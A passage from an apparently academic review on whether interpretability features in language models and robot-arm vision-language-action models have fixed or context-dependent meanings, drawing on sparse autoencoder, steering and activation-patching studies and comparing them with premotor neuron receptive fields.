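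Yang and colleagues also found the rotation when a model played a salesman with an incentive to overstate a product's quality. A salesman may know the truth but say something else, so the setup resembles the fraud test, and the result suggests that late directions can follow what a role says. However, they fitted a new direction for each condition and did not train one to withstand opposite day. "Factual" is too broad a label for the direction in Gemma under either reading, and "true for the role" is still a hypothesis.

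### Coffee, poison and coffins

The factuality direction came from a probe, so researchers chose its label before fitting it. Researchers label sparse autoencoder features after training, based on examples that activate them. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked such labels on Llama 3.1 8B by giving the model short phrases and seeing which words activated each feature.

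One feature, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", activated on words that followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. Another feature, with a label about coffee's origins and cultural significance, activated on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A third, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", activated on "coffee" even in a string of nonsense words, and on coffee terms in German and Japanese text.

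If the stimulus is the current word and the context is the words before it, the first feature needs a context-relative description and the third does not. Either "something to drink" or "the word after 'cup of' or 'drank'" would cover both the coffee and the poison with one relation. The phrase "she sipped poison" could distinguish between these descriptions, because only "something to drink" predicts a response. Neither description requires the feature's meaning to change. The original label named two common drinks and left out the relation.

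The label of a fourth feature, "references to coffee", is simply wrong about the stimulus, and adding context wouldn't fix it. The feature activated on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

Labels were also poor at distinguishing similar features. For each of five coffee-related features in the same layer, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four in only two of the five sets. They selected their examples to test the method and do not present them as representative, so these results show that such failures occur but not how often.

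### Features that seem to follow the current topic

Dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, are a stronger candidate for changing meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that each pair represents the two ends of one line. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, some pairs stay active over long stretches of text and switch when the topic changes.

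In one text, a pair of features seemed to follow facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, but in another they seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference. The researchers asked a language model to label one of these features from five examples at a time. The labels were often specific when all five examples came from one text, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", but became vague when the examples came from different texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

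Sun and colleagues suggest that such features bind to whatever concepts are important in the current text. They tested this by steering:

1. They gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the passages that activated each feature in the pair.
2. They let the model continue the text without steering, and again after steering towards each feature.
3. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first feature's passages, closer to the second's, or unclear.
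4. When steering changed the judgement, they checked whether it had changed in the intended direction.

For one pair in layer 13, 81.5 per cent of the changes were in the intended direction. Across the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge rated 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when it compared the continuations with passages from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when it compared them with passages from other texts.

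The rise in unclear judgements is weak evidence for binding. A feature with one abstract meaning could also cause it, because a passage about a podcast may not help a judge much in classifying a continuation about a casino. The steering results are more informative, since steering brought up specific ideas from the text. But if one feature meant "background information" and the other "current events", steering towards the first in the casino text could also produce facts about the casino. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

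Experimenters could separate these explanations by writing several texts about the same two topics and varying which topic comes first and which provides the background. If a topic's order or role in the text always determines which of the two features is active for it, a constant relation explains the pair. If there is no such rule, "the current topic" doesn't predict which feature will become active for which topic in a new text. For now, "the current topic" is closer to a list than "near the arm" is.

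### How common the failures are

Several studies from 2026 measure failures of labels, but they measure different things.

Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) introduces a labelling system that corrected two published labels. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded to the programming language Dart. The other label mentioned third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *DECODE* (2026) reports that different labelling models often contradict each other about the same feature, and that no correct label exists to check them against.

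Average label scores can also hide problems in the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features contributing the largest share of activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In dictionaries of thousands of features, the ten most frequently active typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation.

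A feature can also disappear when a text is paraphrased. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports this for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. A paraphrase can push a feature just below the cutoff, and this happens mainly to rare features. Whether the feature is active then depends on how strongly other features activate in that context, even if its own meaning stays the same.

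Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts. They removed one feature of Gemma 2 2B at a time, in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$, the consistency of the effect over $n$ contexts is

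$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k).$$

The value is 1 if every removal changes the scores in the same direction. The researchers used three types of autoencoder to test features involved in recalling a city's country. They also tested features involved in copying, rule-following and translation.

| Features | Number tested | One consistent direction | One line, opposite directions |
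|---|---|---|---|
| Country, ReLU autoencoder | 7,715 | 5 | 12 |
| Country, TopK autoencoder | 1,167 | 14 | 0 |
| Country, Matryoshka autoencoder | 1,750 | 6 | 2 |
| Copying, rules and translation, all three | 239 | 3 | 0 |

Consistent directions and outright reversals were both very rare. Between 14 and 36 per cent of the country features had effects that varied within a small number of dimensions. Many others fitted no pattern the method could identify.

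A feature can do the same job in every prompt and still have a $C$ close to 0, so these figures don't mean that almost every feature changes its meaning. If a feature helps to copy a word, removing it should affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and the two changes may be nearly perpendicular. The description "copies the earlier word" would still fit the feature in both prompts, even though the words it promotes would differ. The study also used one layer of one small model and structured prompts, so its low rate of reversals is weak evidence about long conversations.

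Other tests found more stability. *Don't Ask* (2026) retested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity on the second to tenth turns of conversations. The probes still separated high from low states in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the separation was significant in 31. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that features trained only on text also responded to images of the same concepts. In image models, *Beyond Semantics* (2026) scores how much a feature's activation changes when the surrounding crop shifts slightly, which separates features that rely on local details from those that use the wider scene.

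None of these studies estimates the share of features whose meaning changes with context. An estimate would require testing the labels of a random sample of features in contexts the labelling examples did not cover, and checking whether a better fixed label could explain each case where the original label fails.

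## Features in networks that control robot arms

For a network that controls a robot arm, the context can be the position of the arm, as in the monkey recordings. In a simulator, researchers can place the arm and the objects anywhere and record the activity of every unit. These networks are therefore the closest artificial counterpart to the premotor experiments, although researchers have mostly used them to study other questions.

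### From camera images to arm movements

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the white mug on the plate" and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs arm movements. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) mainly studied π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The larger part of π0.5, the backbone, turns each camera image into 256 tokens and processes them with the instruction and the robot's state. A smaller part, the action expert, uses the backbone's activations to produce the next 50 actions. In their simulations, the robot carried out five of these actions before the model received new images.

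The robot has one camera that views the whole table and another mounted on its wrist. An object in the middle of the wrist camera's image is straight in front of the gripper, wherever the gripper is. A feature that responds to one part of that image therefore has a receptive field that moves through the room with the gripper, even if the network never combines the positions of the object and the arm. A monkey's brain has to combine these positions to produce a receptive field that moves with the hand, because the monkey's eyes don't move with its hand.

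*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes each of π0.5's actions as seven numbers: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Because π0.5 outputs a displacement, where the gripper ends up also depends on where it starts.

### General and memorised features

Swann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA, an open robot model. They averaged the activations of all tokens in a layer to get one vector per time step. They then compared each feature's activity with video of the robot, and judged 95 of 120 sampled features interpretable because their activity consistently matched a recognisable event or visual state.

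They called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes, and memorised if it responded to a particular episode or scene. To sort thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand for each of two datasets and fitted a classifier. For LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the result was

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,m - 0.36\,\ell),$$

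where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid that turns the score into a probability and $c$ is the share of episodes in which the feature is active. Within those episodes, $o$ is the average number of times it switches on, $m$ its average peak activation and $\ell$ the share of the episode that each burst lasts.

| Model and training data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 (2.6%) | 6,987 (97.4%) |
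| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 (10.8%) | 5,930 (89.2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 (0.4%) | 9,347 (99.6%) |

DROID consists of recordings from real robots and is much more varied. A sample of 2,000 episodes had 1,545 different instructions, compared with 40 tasks in LIBERO. More varied training data was thus associated with more general features, although using a separate classifier for each dataset could explain part of the difference. Longer training on DROID slightly lowered the features' median probability of being general, from 0.190 to 0.181. With a training method that protects the backbone from being overwritten, the median was 0.206.

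The classifier also misses some general features. One feature was active in 73 per cent of LIBERO episodes, across all kinds of scenes, but only in the first 20 time steps. Swann and colleagues think it encodes the arm's "home" position. Because it switches on only once per episode, the formula gives it a 0.27 probability of being general, which would rise only to 0.37 if it appeared in every episode. The true share of general features is therefore probably higher than the classifier's estimate.

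Of the features in the study, this one has the label that comes closest to describing the arm's own pose. But the objects are also in their original places at the start of an episode, so the feature could be responding to the undisturbed scene. Returning the arm to its home position after it has moved the objects would distinguish between these explanations.

### Steering towards an object or a destination

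One general feature was active when the gripper was above the object it was about to grasp, and became more active as the object moved to the centre of the wrist camera's image. Another was active while the arm carried an object, and became more active as the arm neared the destination. Swann and colleagues added each feature's direction to the activations from the tenth time step onwards, in three simulated tasks per feature. Adding the first direction made the arm hover above the object without picking it up. Adding the second made the arm skip the object and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

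Steering with the second feature moved the arm to a plate in some tasks and to a basket in another, so the feature cannot represent a single place in the room or a single stored movement. "Towards the destination of the current task" describes it better. But LIBERO's scenes vary little, and the model might have memorised where the destination is in each. Moving the basket during steering would show whether the arm follows it. "Gripper above the object" also describes a relation, but the feature with that label may only be responding to the object's position in the wrist camera's image.

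Many other features with clear activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects. Steering with memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in a particular direction and sometimes seemed to replay a memorised behaviour.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that editing single features in π0.5's backbone had hardly any effect. The editing methods may explain why their results differ from those of Swann and colleagues. Swann and colleagues added a fixed vector whether or not the feature was active, while Jin and colleagues multiplied the feature's current activation, which has no effect when the feature is inactive.

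Jin and colleagues chose features by their activity around events in the gripper's path, such as a grasp or a release. They grouped these events by camera images, robot state and time as well as position, because a grasp and a release can happen in almost the same place. A label that gave only the gripper's position would not distinguish the two.

### Moving activations from one task to another

Grant and colleagues studied five vision-language-action models and one robot model without language. They recorded a model's activations during one task, A, then started a different task, B, in another scene and replaced the model's activations with the recorded ones at every time step. To see which task the arm was following, they compared its actions $a_t$ with those from normal runs of both tasks:

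$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B).$$

A positive value means the action is more like task A. With π0.5, the arm's behaviour was closer to task A in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, and the arm completed task B in 2.6 per cent.

A later version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports over 420,000 episodes instead of 394,000, but it describes the same study and repeats many of its results, so the two versions are not independent evidence. The later version adds a control that replaces the recorded activations with random vectors of the same length. Only 22 per cent of 50 episodes then resembled task A, so disturbing the network alone is not enough to produce the effect.

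The results for other models are less clear. X-VLA followed task A in 99.8 per cent of the episodes that could be classified, but 60 per cent of episodes were too close to classify. A measure based on the gripper's velocity gave 52.8 per cent for X-VLA and lowered the figure for GR00T N1.5 from 57 per cent to 6.7 per cent.

The later version concludes that the models run "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to absolute positions in the workspace. The arm reached towards where task A's objects would have been. But in the main π0.5 experiment, the researchers replaced activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action tokens. The model computes its output from these activations, so the arm would largely repeat the recorded actions regardless of how the model represents space.

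The experiment also cannot distinguish a place from a movement. Suppose that in task A the gripper starts at 0 cm and moves 30 cm to the right. If it starts at 0 cm again, it ends at 30 cm whether it repeats the movement or goes to the same place. If it started at −10 cm, it would end at 20 cm by repeating the movement and at 30 cm by going to the same place.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not settled the reference frame, and propose moving the robot and all the objects together. This would distinguish positions in the room from positions relative to the robot's base, but not positions relative to the base from positions relative to the objects, because the base and the objects would move together. A more informative test would change only the gripper's starting position and replace activations in an early layer at the first time step, so that the model then has to respond to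 what its cameras show.

Tests without replacement provide better evidence of memorised paths. In a benchmark that the later version cites, small changes in the objects' positions cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent. A model that reliably located objects relative to the gripper should have done better. The result is equally consistent with the model having stored a place or a movement.

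### Averaging over tokens

Grant and colleagues also tested whether a sparse autoencoder keeps the information needed to control the robot. They replaced π0.5's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the robot on ten LIBERO tasks. The robot succeeded in 1,862 of 2,500 episodes with the original activations and in 1,748 when the autoencoder reconstructed each token separately. It succeeded in only nine episodes when the autoencoder reconstructed the average over tokens and they put the result back at every position.

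In π0.5, the tokens for early actions carry the initial direction of movement, and those for later actions carry fine adjustments. Averaging the tokens removes these differences. If the plan is to lower the gripper by 4 cm and then raise it by 4 cm, the average action is to stay still. The autoencoder still explained 95 to 98 per cent of the variance, because this figure measures only how well it reconstructs the average.

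The first version of the study presented token-by-token processing as necessary for most models. The later version finds that this depends on the model:

| Model | Success, token by token | Success, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 81% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

Swann and colleagues also used averages, but they steered by adding a direction to the original activations, so they kept the differences between tokens. Their labels for events such as grasping may therefore be sound. Averages are much less suitable for mapping receptive fields, because most of the backbone's tokens come from image patches, and averaging discards the information about which patch each activation came from. The researchers tried keeping the words of the instruction separate, but still reduced each image to one vector.

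### Position as one feature or many

Even a token-by-token autoencoder can make a position hard to recognise. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes dictionaries in which each feature has several numbers instead of one. A feature with three numbers contributes $z_g D_g$ to the activation vector, where $z_g$ holds the numbers and $D_g$ holds three directions. The length of $z_g$ is the feature's strength, and the direction of $z_g$ can show, for example, the gripper's position.

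In the robot model MolmoAct2, one such feature tracked the gripper's position continuously, while each feature of an ordinary autoencoder covered a different region. A label such as "gripper at the front left" could therefore be correct for an ordinary feature but omit that the feature covers only part of a continuous variable, the gripper's position.

The researchers also steered the model's choice between two objects at opposite ends of a table, without changing the images or the instruction. In a late layer, changing one three-number feature reproduced 99.7 per cent of the effect of replacing the full activation, and changing one ordinary feature reproduced 98.2 per cent. These features clearly influence where the arm goes, but switching objects changes the target's position on the table, its position relative to the gripper and the movement needed to reach it. The result is therefore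 consistent with the features representing any of the three.

### An experiment with arm poses and tools

No published study appears to have mapped one unit's preferred input across arm poses or tools in a vision-language-action model, though in such a new field one could easily go unnoticed. Other studies cover different topics, such as how π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 use language (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026). The small simulated agents that learned action values had units whose fields moved with a limb, but those agents received the positions of objects and body parts directly, not camera images.

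The missing experiment would be fairly easy in a simulator. The experimenter puts the gripper at five positions across a table and, for each position, places a cup at every point of a 9-by-9 grid. The main camera and the instruction stay the same. The model processes each of the 405 arrangements once, without moving the arm, while the experimenter records every feature at every token. These recordings give a map of each feature's activation across cup positions for each gripper position. The experimenter then finds the shift that best aligns the maps for two gripper positions. Dividing that shift by the distance between the gripper positions gives $k$, the fraction of the gripper's movement that the field follows.

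The experimenter would repeat the measurements while holding the wrist camera's image constant. If the field stops following the gripper, the feature may only be responding to one part of that image. If the field still follows the gripper, the network must be combining the cup's position with the gripper's. Pairing joint readings from one pose with images from another would then show whether the network relies on the joint readings or the images to locate the gripper, much as the false arm did in the monkey experiments.

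The possibility that a feature represents a planned movement is harder to rule out. To reach a cup, the gripper has to move by exactly the cup's position relative to the gripper, so a feature that represents this movement would have the same map as one that represents the cup's relative position. The experimenter can distinguish the two by adding a second object and instructing the robot to pick that up instead. The table shows the expected responses of a feature that responds most to a cup at 30 cm when the gripper is at 0 cm.

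| What the feature stands for | Preferred cup position with the gripper at 20 cm | Response to the cup when the target is another object |
|---|---|---|
| A place in the room | 30 cm | Remains |
| A place relative to the gripper | 50 cm | Remains |
| A movement of 30 cm to the right | 50 cm | Disappears, unless the other object needs the same movement |

Steering the feature from several starting positions of the arm would test its effect on movement. The arm's paths should meet at one spot if the feature specifies a place in the room, and run parallel if it specifies a movement or a place relative to the gripper.

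In the tool experiment, the gripper would hold a 20 cm rod. The experimenter would map the receptive fields before and after training the model to pull objects closer with the rod, and compare the same places as in the test proposed for monkeys with rakes. Expectation of food could explain the monkey results, but it would not explain changes in a model that learned by imitating demonstrations. A stronger response only at the tip would still be ambiguous, because training might only have made that part of the image more important.

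Some of these arrangements would be unlike anything in the training data, which might make the activations hard to interpret. The experimenter should start with arm poses that occur in training and check that the robot can still pick up the cup from each one. Because small changes in object position reduce π0.5's performance so much, a model trained on more varied scenes would be a better first choice than the LIBERO version.

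## Differences between neurons and artificial units

Brains and artificial networks differ in several ways that affect how well fixed labels are likely to work. One difference is that an experimenter can return a network to exactly the same state before each trial. The proposed experiment with the cup and the gripper requires this for 405 arrangements of one scene, which no experimenter could do with a monkey. Another difference is that a trained network's weights do not change, which is the basis of the best argument that a feature has a single meaning.

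### Fixed weights and changing synapses

A language model applies the same weights to every token of every conversation until its developer trains it again. If a feature responds differently after a long conversation, the activations from the earlier text must have caused the change.

A brain can change while an experimenter records from it. Synapses, the connections between neurons, grow stronger or weaker with use, and these changes can last from less than a second to years. Chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline also alter how readily neurons fire. In the small group of neurons that controls a crab's stomach, such chemicals can change the firing rhythm even though the same cells stay connected. Training also changes the brain over longer periods, as it seems to have done in the monkeys that watched their hands on a monitor.

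In the debate between Burnston and Barack, the rule $D_p(c)$ depended on $p$, the state of a part's connections and chemistry. In a trained network $p$ is constant, so a correct rule stays correct. This favours fixed descriptions only in a limited sense, since the description the rule gives may still vary with the context $c$. Attention heads also have some of the same effect as changing synapses, because the strength of the link between two tokens depends on the text.

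### Recording, replaying and intervening

Researchers with access to a network can record every activation, and rerunning the same text gives the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. Graziano and colleagues needed about ten trials per path and a statistical test to show that S86's receptive field had moved. In a network, one run for each combination of stimulus and context would be enough.

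Artificial units can be tested in many more contexts than neurons can, which makes both fixed and context-dependent descriptions easier to test but favours neither. A fixed label that has held up in thousands of contexts has better support than any label for a premotor cell. The tests can never be exhaustive, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens.

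Interventions are also more precise in networks. Researchers can add a direction at one layer and one token and leave everything else as it was, whereas a drug injected into a rat's nucleus accumbens reaches many neurons at once. This precision matters most for labels that describe effects. Lampinen and colleagues used it to show that the same steering direction had opposite effects with and without the chakras conversation, which is evidence for a context-relative description. But steering can produce activations that no text would produce, so its effects may differ from what the feature ordinarily does.

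### Choosing a direction

S86 is a cell whether or not a simple label fits it. Researchers studying a network can examine any direction in activation space, so if the label for one direction fails in a new context, they can try a different direction.

Suppose a layer has two units, and we subtract its activations for an incorrect answer from those for a correct one. The difference is (3, 1) with no preceding text and (−2, 1) after a conversation. The second unit is more active for the correct answer in both cases, but the first is more active for it only when there is no preceding text. A researcher who could choose any direction would pick (0, 1) and report that its meaning is constant.

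This freedom favours fixed descriptions, but partly for a trivial reason. Let $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ be differences of this kind from $n$ contexts. If they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a direction $w$ with

$$w \cdot \delta_i = 1 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In an activation vector of 2,000 numbers, up to 2,000 differences between activations can be linearly independent. If they are, a single direction can fit all of them, even if the contexts have little in common. A direction that works in all the contexts used to choose it is therefore weak evidence of a constant meaning unless it also works in new ones. The same caution applies when neuroscientists choose weights to combine the firing of many cells.

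### Text and bodies as context

A monkey's context includes its posture, muscle tension, thirst and attention, and its movements change what it sees and feels next. The experimenters could hold some of this constant but could not list all of it. A language model's output also becomes part of its input, but the text is a complete record of that history, so a researcher can copy the whole context and change one sentence.

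Context-relative descriptions are more likely to suit neurons because animals have bodies. An animal has to reach for or avoid objects from many postures, and the right movement depends on where the object is relative to a limb. Context matters in a similar way when a language model has to copy a name from earlier in the text or work out what "it" refers to. There is no obvious reason for the meaning of other features, such as one for French text, to depend on context.

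Dependence on context is also easier to measure for these neurons, because the arm and the object have positions in the same space. The fraction $k$ can therefore express how far a receptive field follows the arm. In a language model, the distance between two conversations can't be compared with the distance between two words, so researchers have to propose a relation, such as "true for the role", before they can test it.

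### The argument from fixed weights

A later part of a network "reads" a direction if its weights make its input depend on how far the activation vector extends along that direction. The best argument for fixed meanings starts from these weights:

1. The weights that read a direction are the same in every context.
2. What a direction means is what its readers do with it.

The direction therefore has one meaning. If a label fails in some context, the label was wrong from the start.

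One strength of the argument is that it does not depend on which texts a labelling model was given. It also partly answers Brette's complaint about neural codes, because it ties meaning to the parts of the network that use the signal rather than to an observer. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) states the first premise, that weights describe "the direct effect of each unit on another in every context".

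### The invariant-subspace theorem

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument. They define a context as a sequence of tokens and a position in it, and write $h(c)$ for the activation vector at that position. A "semantic feature" is a property $f$, such as the country a phrase describes, that has a value in each context. The theorem is about whether such a property has the same place in activation space in every context.

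They call a property communicable if it meets two conditions. First, at least two different contexts must share a value, as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" do. Second, a linear readout must recover the value in every context. For the model's output, this means that

$$\phi^{\top} W_U\, h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for all } c,$$

where the matrix $W_U$ turns the activation vector into a score for each possible next token, $\phi$ holds the weights of a sum over those scores, and $g$ turns the property's values into numbers.

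By the theorem, if a property is communicable, the part of the activation vector that carries it lies in the same subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) in every context. The proof combines $\phi$ and $W_U$ into one vector, $w = W_U^{\top}\phi$. Two contexts with the same value must give the same $w \cdot h(c)$, so their activation vectors can differ only at right angles to $w$. For example, if $w$ is (0.8, 0.6), the activation vectors (4, 3) and (1, 7) both give 5. The difference between them, (−3, 4), gives 0, so it does not affect this readout.

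For a property with two values, the subspace is a line, and

$$h(c) = \alpha(c)\,d + \eta(c),$$

where $\eta(c)$ is at right angles to $d$. The direction $d$ is the same in every context, but its strength $\alpha(c)$ can vary. So the theorem allows gain modulation but not a direction that rotates with the context.

The theorem assumes that layers add their outputs to a running total, that the same weights apply at every position, and that certain readouts are linear. Standard language models meet these assumptions. The definition's phrase "for all $c$" is more demanding because it requires one linear readout to work in every context, which a critic of fixed meanings would question. The refitted factuality probe in Gemma failed this requirement because it reversed on the topic of the chakras conversation, and the theorem does not show that a better readout exists. The definition requires only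 that some $\phi$ exists, but the second premise of the argument depends on whether the model uses that readout.

Saurez and colleagues tested the role of linear readouts by training a two-layer model to do division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. The model was right about 95 per cent of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20 per cent of the time. In runs from some random starting points, the model learned to arrange the numbers in a circle, which suits modular arithmetic, and the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear readout therefore allows representations that a linear probe decodes poorly. However, 20 per cent is far above the 1 per cent or so expected from guessing. The experiment also does not show that every property has a constant direction in a model with a linear output.

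Other experiments used the activations for a class name, such as "France", as the direction for that class, then classified examples that did not contain the name by how strongly their activations pointed along each direction. In Llama 3 8B, this put 84 per cent of animals in the correct one of six groups, such as mammals and birds, and 52 per cent of emotional sentences in the correct one of six emotions. In GPT-2 Small the figures were 25 and 17 per cent, and the second is no better than guessing. These figures come from whichever attention head did best on each task, so they are somewhat inflated. The results support a constant direction across different wordings, but the examples were short and did not test long conversations or role play.

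The researchers also combined a set of fruits with a set of companies. Accuracy was 69 per cent with one "Apple" direction for both the fruit and the company, and 65.7 per cent with separate directions. They concluded that context changes how strong each sense is, not which directions are present. The result is weak support for this, because a classifier with a single "Apple" class does not have to tell the two senses apart.

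### Constant direct effects and varying total effects

The first premise is true of direct effects. If a later unit has weights $v$, adding $\alpha d$ to the activations it receives changes its input by $\alpha\,(v \cdot d)$, whatever the text. But the unit's response to this change depends on the rest of its input.

Suppose steering adds 2 to the input of each of two ReLU units, P and Q. The model's score for "yes" rises by P's output and falls by Q's output.

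| Context | Other input to P | Other input to Q | Change in P's output | Change in Q's output | Change in the score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −5 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Second | −5 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

The weights and the added direction are the same in both contexts, but the effect on "yes" reverses. A mechanism like this could explain the reversed steering effect in Gemma, though nobody has identified the cause.

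Other parts of a language model only change the strength of a direct effect, which is gain modulation. Before each layer, normalisation divides the activation vector by a measure of its size. Saurez and colleagues prove that this turns a constant direction into another constant direction, with a strength that depends on the whole vector. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens in proportion to an attention weight. If that weight is 0.6 in one text and 0.01 in another, a direction at the earlier token has the same kind of effect in both, but the effect is 60 times stronger in the first.

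A feature can also change the attention weights, and then its effect depends on the rest of the text. Suppose it adds 2 to the score that determines how much attention a token receives. If the only other token has an equal score, the first token's share of attention rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If the other token's score starts 6 points higher, the share rises from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. What the head copies also depends on the token, so the same feature could make "Anna" more likely in one text and "Boris" in another. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not cover features that work this way.

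Some network features influence attention in the next layer. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes each feature by an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the activations. Liu and Deng predicted from the weights alone which features would influence attention in the next layer. They then removed each feature from the text that activated it most, and compared the effect with that of removing another feature that was active on the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length. Removing features that affect where a token's attention goes typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as the comparison did, depending on the layer and model. For features that affect how much attention a token receives, the ratio was 9 to 37. Liu and Deng tested each feature on only one text,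 so the results confirm that these features influence attention but not that they do so in the same way in other texts.

One way to handle these complications is to study a single prompt, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do in *Circuit Tracing*. They hold the attention weights and normalisation at their values for that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear and lets them draw a graph of how features lead to the output. When the prompt was the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by "(N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph linked this output to the last three words of the name and showed little influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention, which the graph leaves out.

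A graph like this applies to one prompt. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that the parts of a model that produce an answer differ between prompts even within one task, and that averaging over prompts can hide these differences.

When Hoang and colleagues remove a feature, the immediate change in the activations always lies along the feature's decoder vector, but the change in the output rarely has a consistent direction. The same set of features can nonetheless contribute to the same task in many prompts. In one task, the model has to find trigger words in a list and give the label that earlier examples paired with them, and the correct label differs between prompts. Removing nine features together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, whereas removing nine others with similar activity left it at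 93.6 per cent on average.

The argument from fixed weights therefore depends on what "do" means in the second premise. If "do" refers to the direct effect on each reader's input, the conclusion follows, but the meaning does not predict the model's behaviour. If it refers to the total effect on the output, the meaning can vary. A defender could say that the meaning is the whole rule for the effect in each context. But, as with Barack's constant competences, even a random direction has such a rule.

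Some direct effects serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer model that can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". The strongest direct link from "IN" makes "utions" more likely, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this link affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers attribute such links to the model having to fit many connections into few dimensions. When they ranked links by their average effect on the model's output, the links to "T" and "E" came first and second, and the link to "utions" dropped far down the list. Removing the 70 per cent of links with the least effect raised average prediction error by only 0.01 nats. So even if the meaning of "IN" is its downstream effects, researchers need to know which contexts occur in practice to tell which effects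 matter.

### One feature's fixed and prompt-specific links

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, compare links found from the weights with links found on a particular prompt. They use transcoders, networks of sparse features trained to imitate the nonlinear units in a layer. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times (d \cdot e),$$

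where $d$ is the earlier feature's decoder vector and $e$ is the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the text, but $d \cdot e$ does not.

One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B is active on forms of the word "all". From the weights alone, the researchers found strong links to it from one feature in layer 18 and one in layer 16. When they traced its inputs on the prompt "The team completed all", both links appeared again, along with others that depended on the earlier words in the prompt. The word "all" contributed 8.91 and the layer-18 feature 8.03.

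The weights were less reliable for direct links from words. They linked the layer-20 feature most strongly to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of these words activated it. The layer-18 feature was simpler because the weights correctly linked it to forms of "all". On the same prompt, the word contributed 60.67, and the next largest input contributed 8.39.

"The word 'all'" is a reasonable fixed label for what activates the layer-20 feature, and the prompt-specific links do not refute it. They do show that the feature has inputs beyond the two weight-based links. The researchers traced only one prompt, so they could not tell whether these other inputs are ever strong enough to activate the feature without the word or suppress it when the word is present.

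In other cases, a fixed link matters only in the right context. A layer-3 feature that is active on Python code for drawing graphs has a strong link from a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted", but those words alone did not activate the layer-3 feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore kept a weight-based description only if the words in it activated the feature in isolation. Such descriptions were available for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. A word that activates a feature in isolation may fail to do so in some longer texts, so these percentages are not estimates of how many features are independent of context.

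### What activates a feature and what it causes

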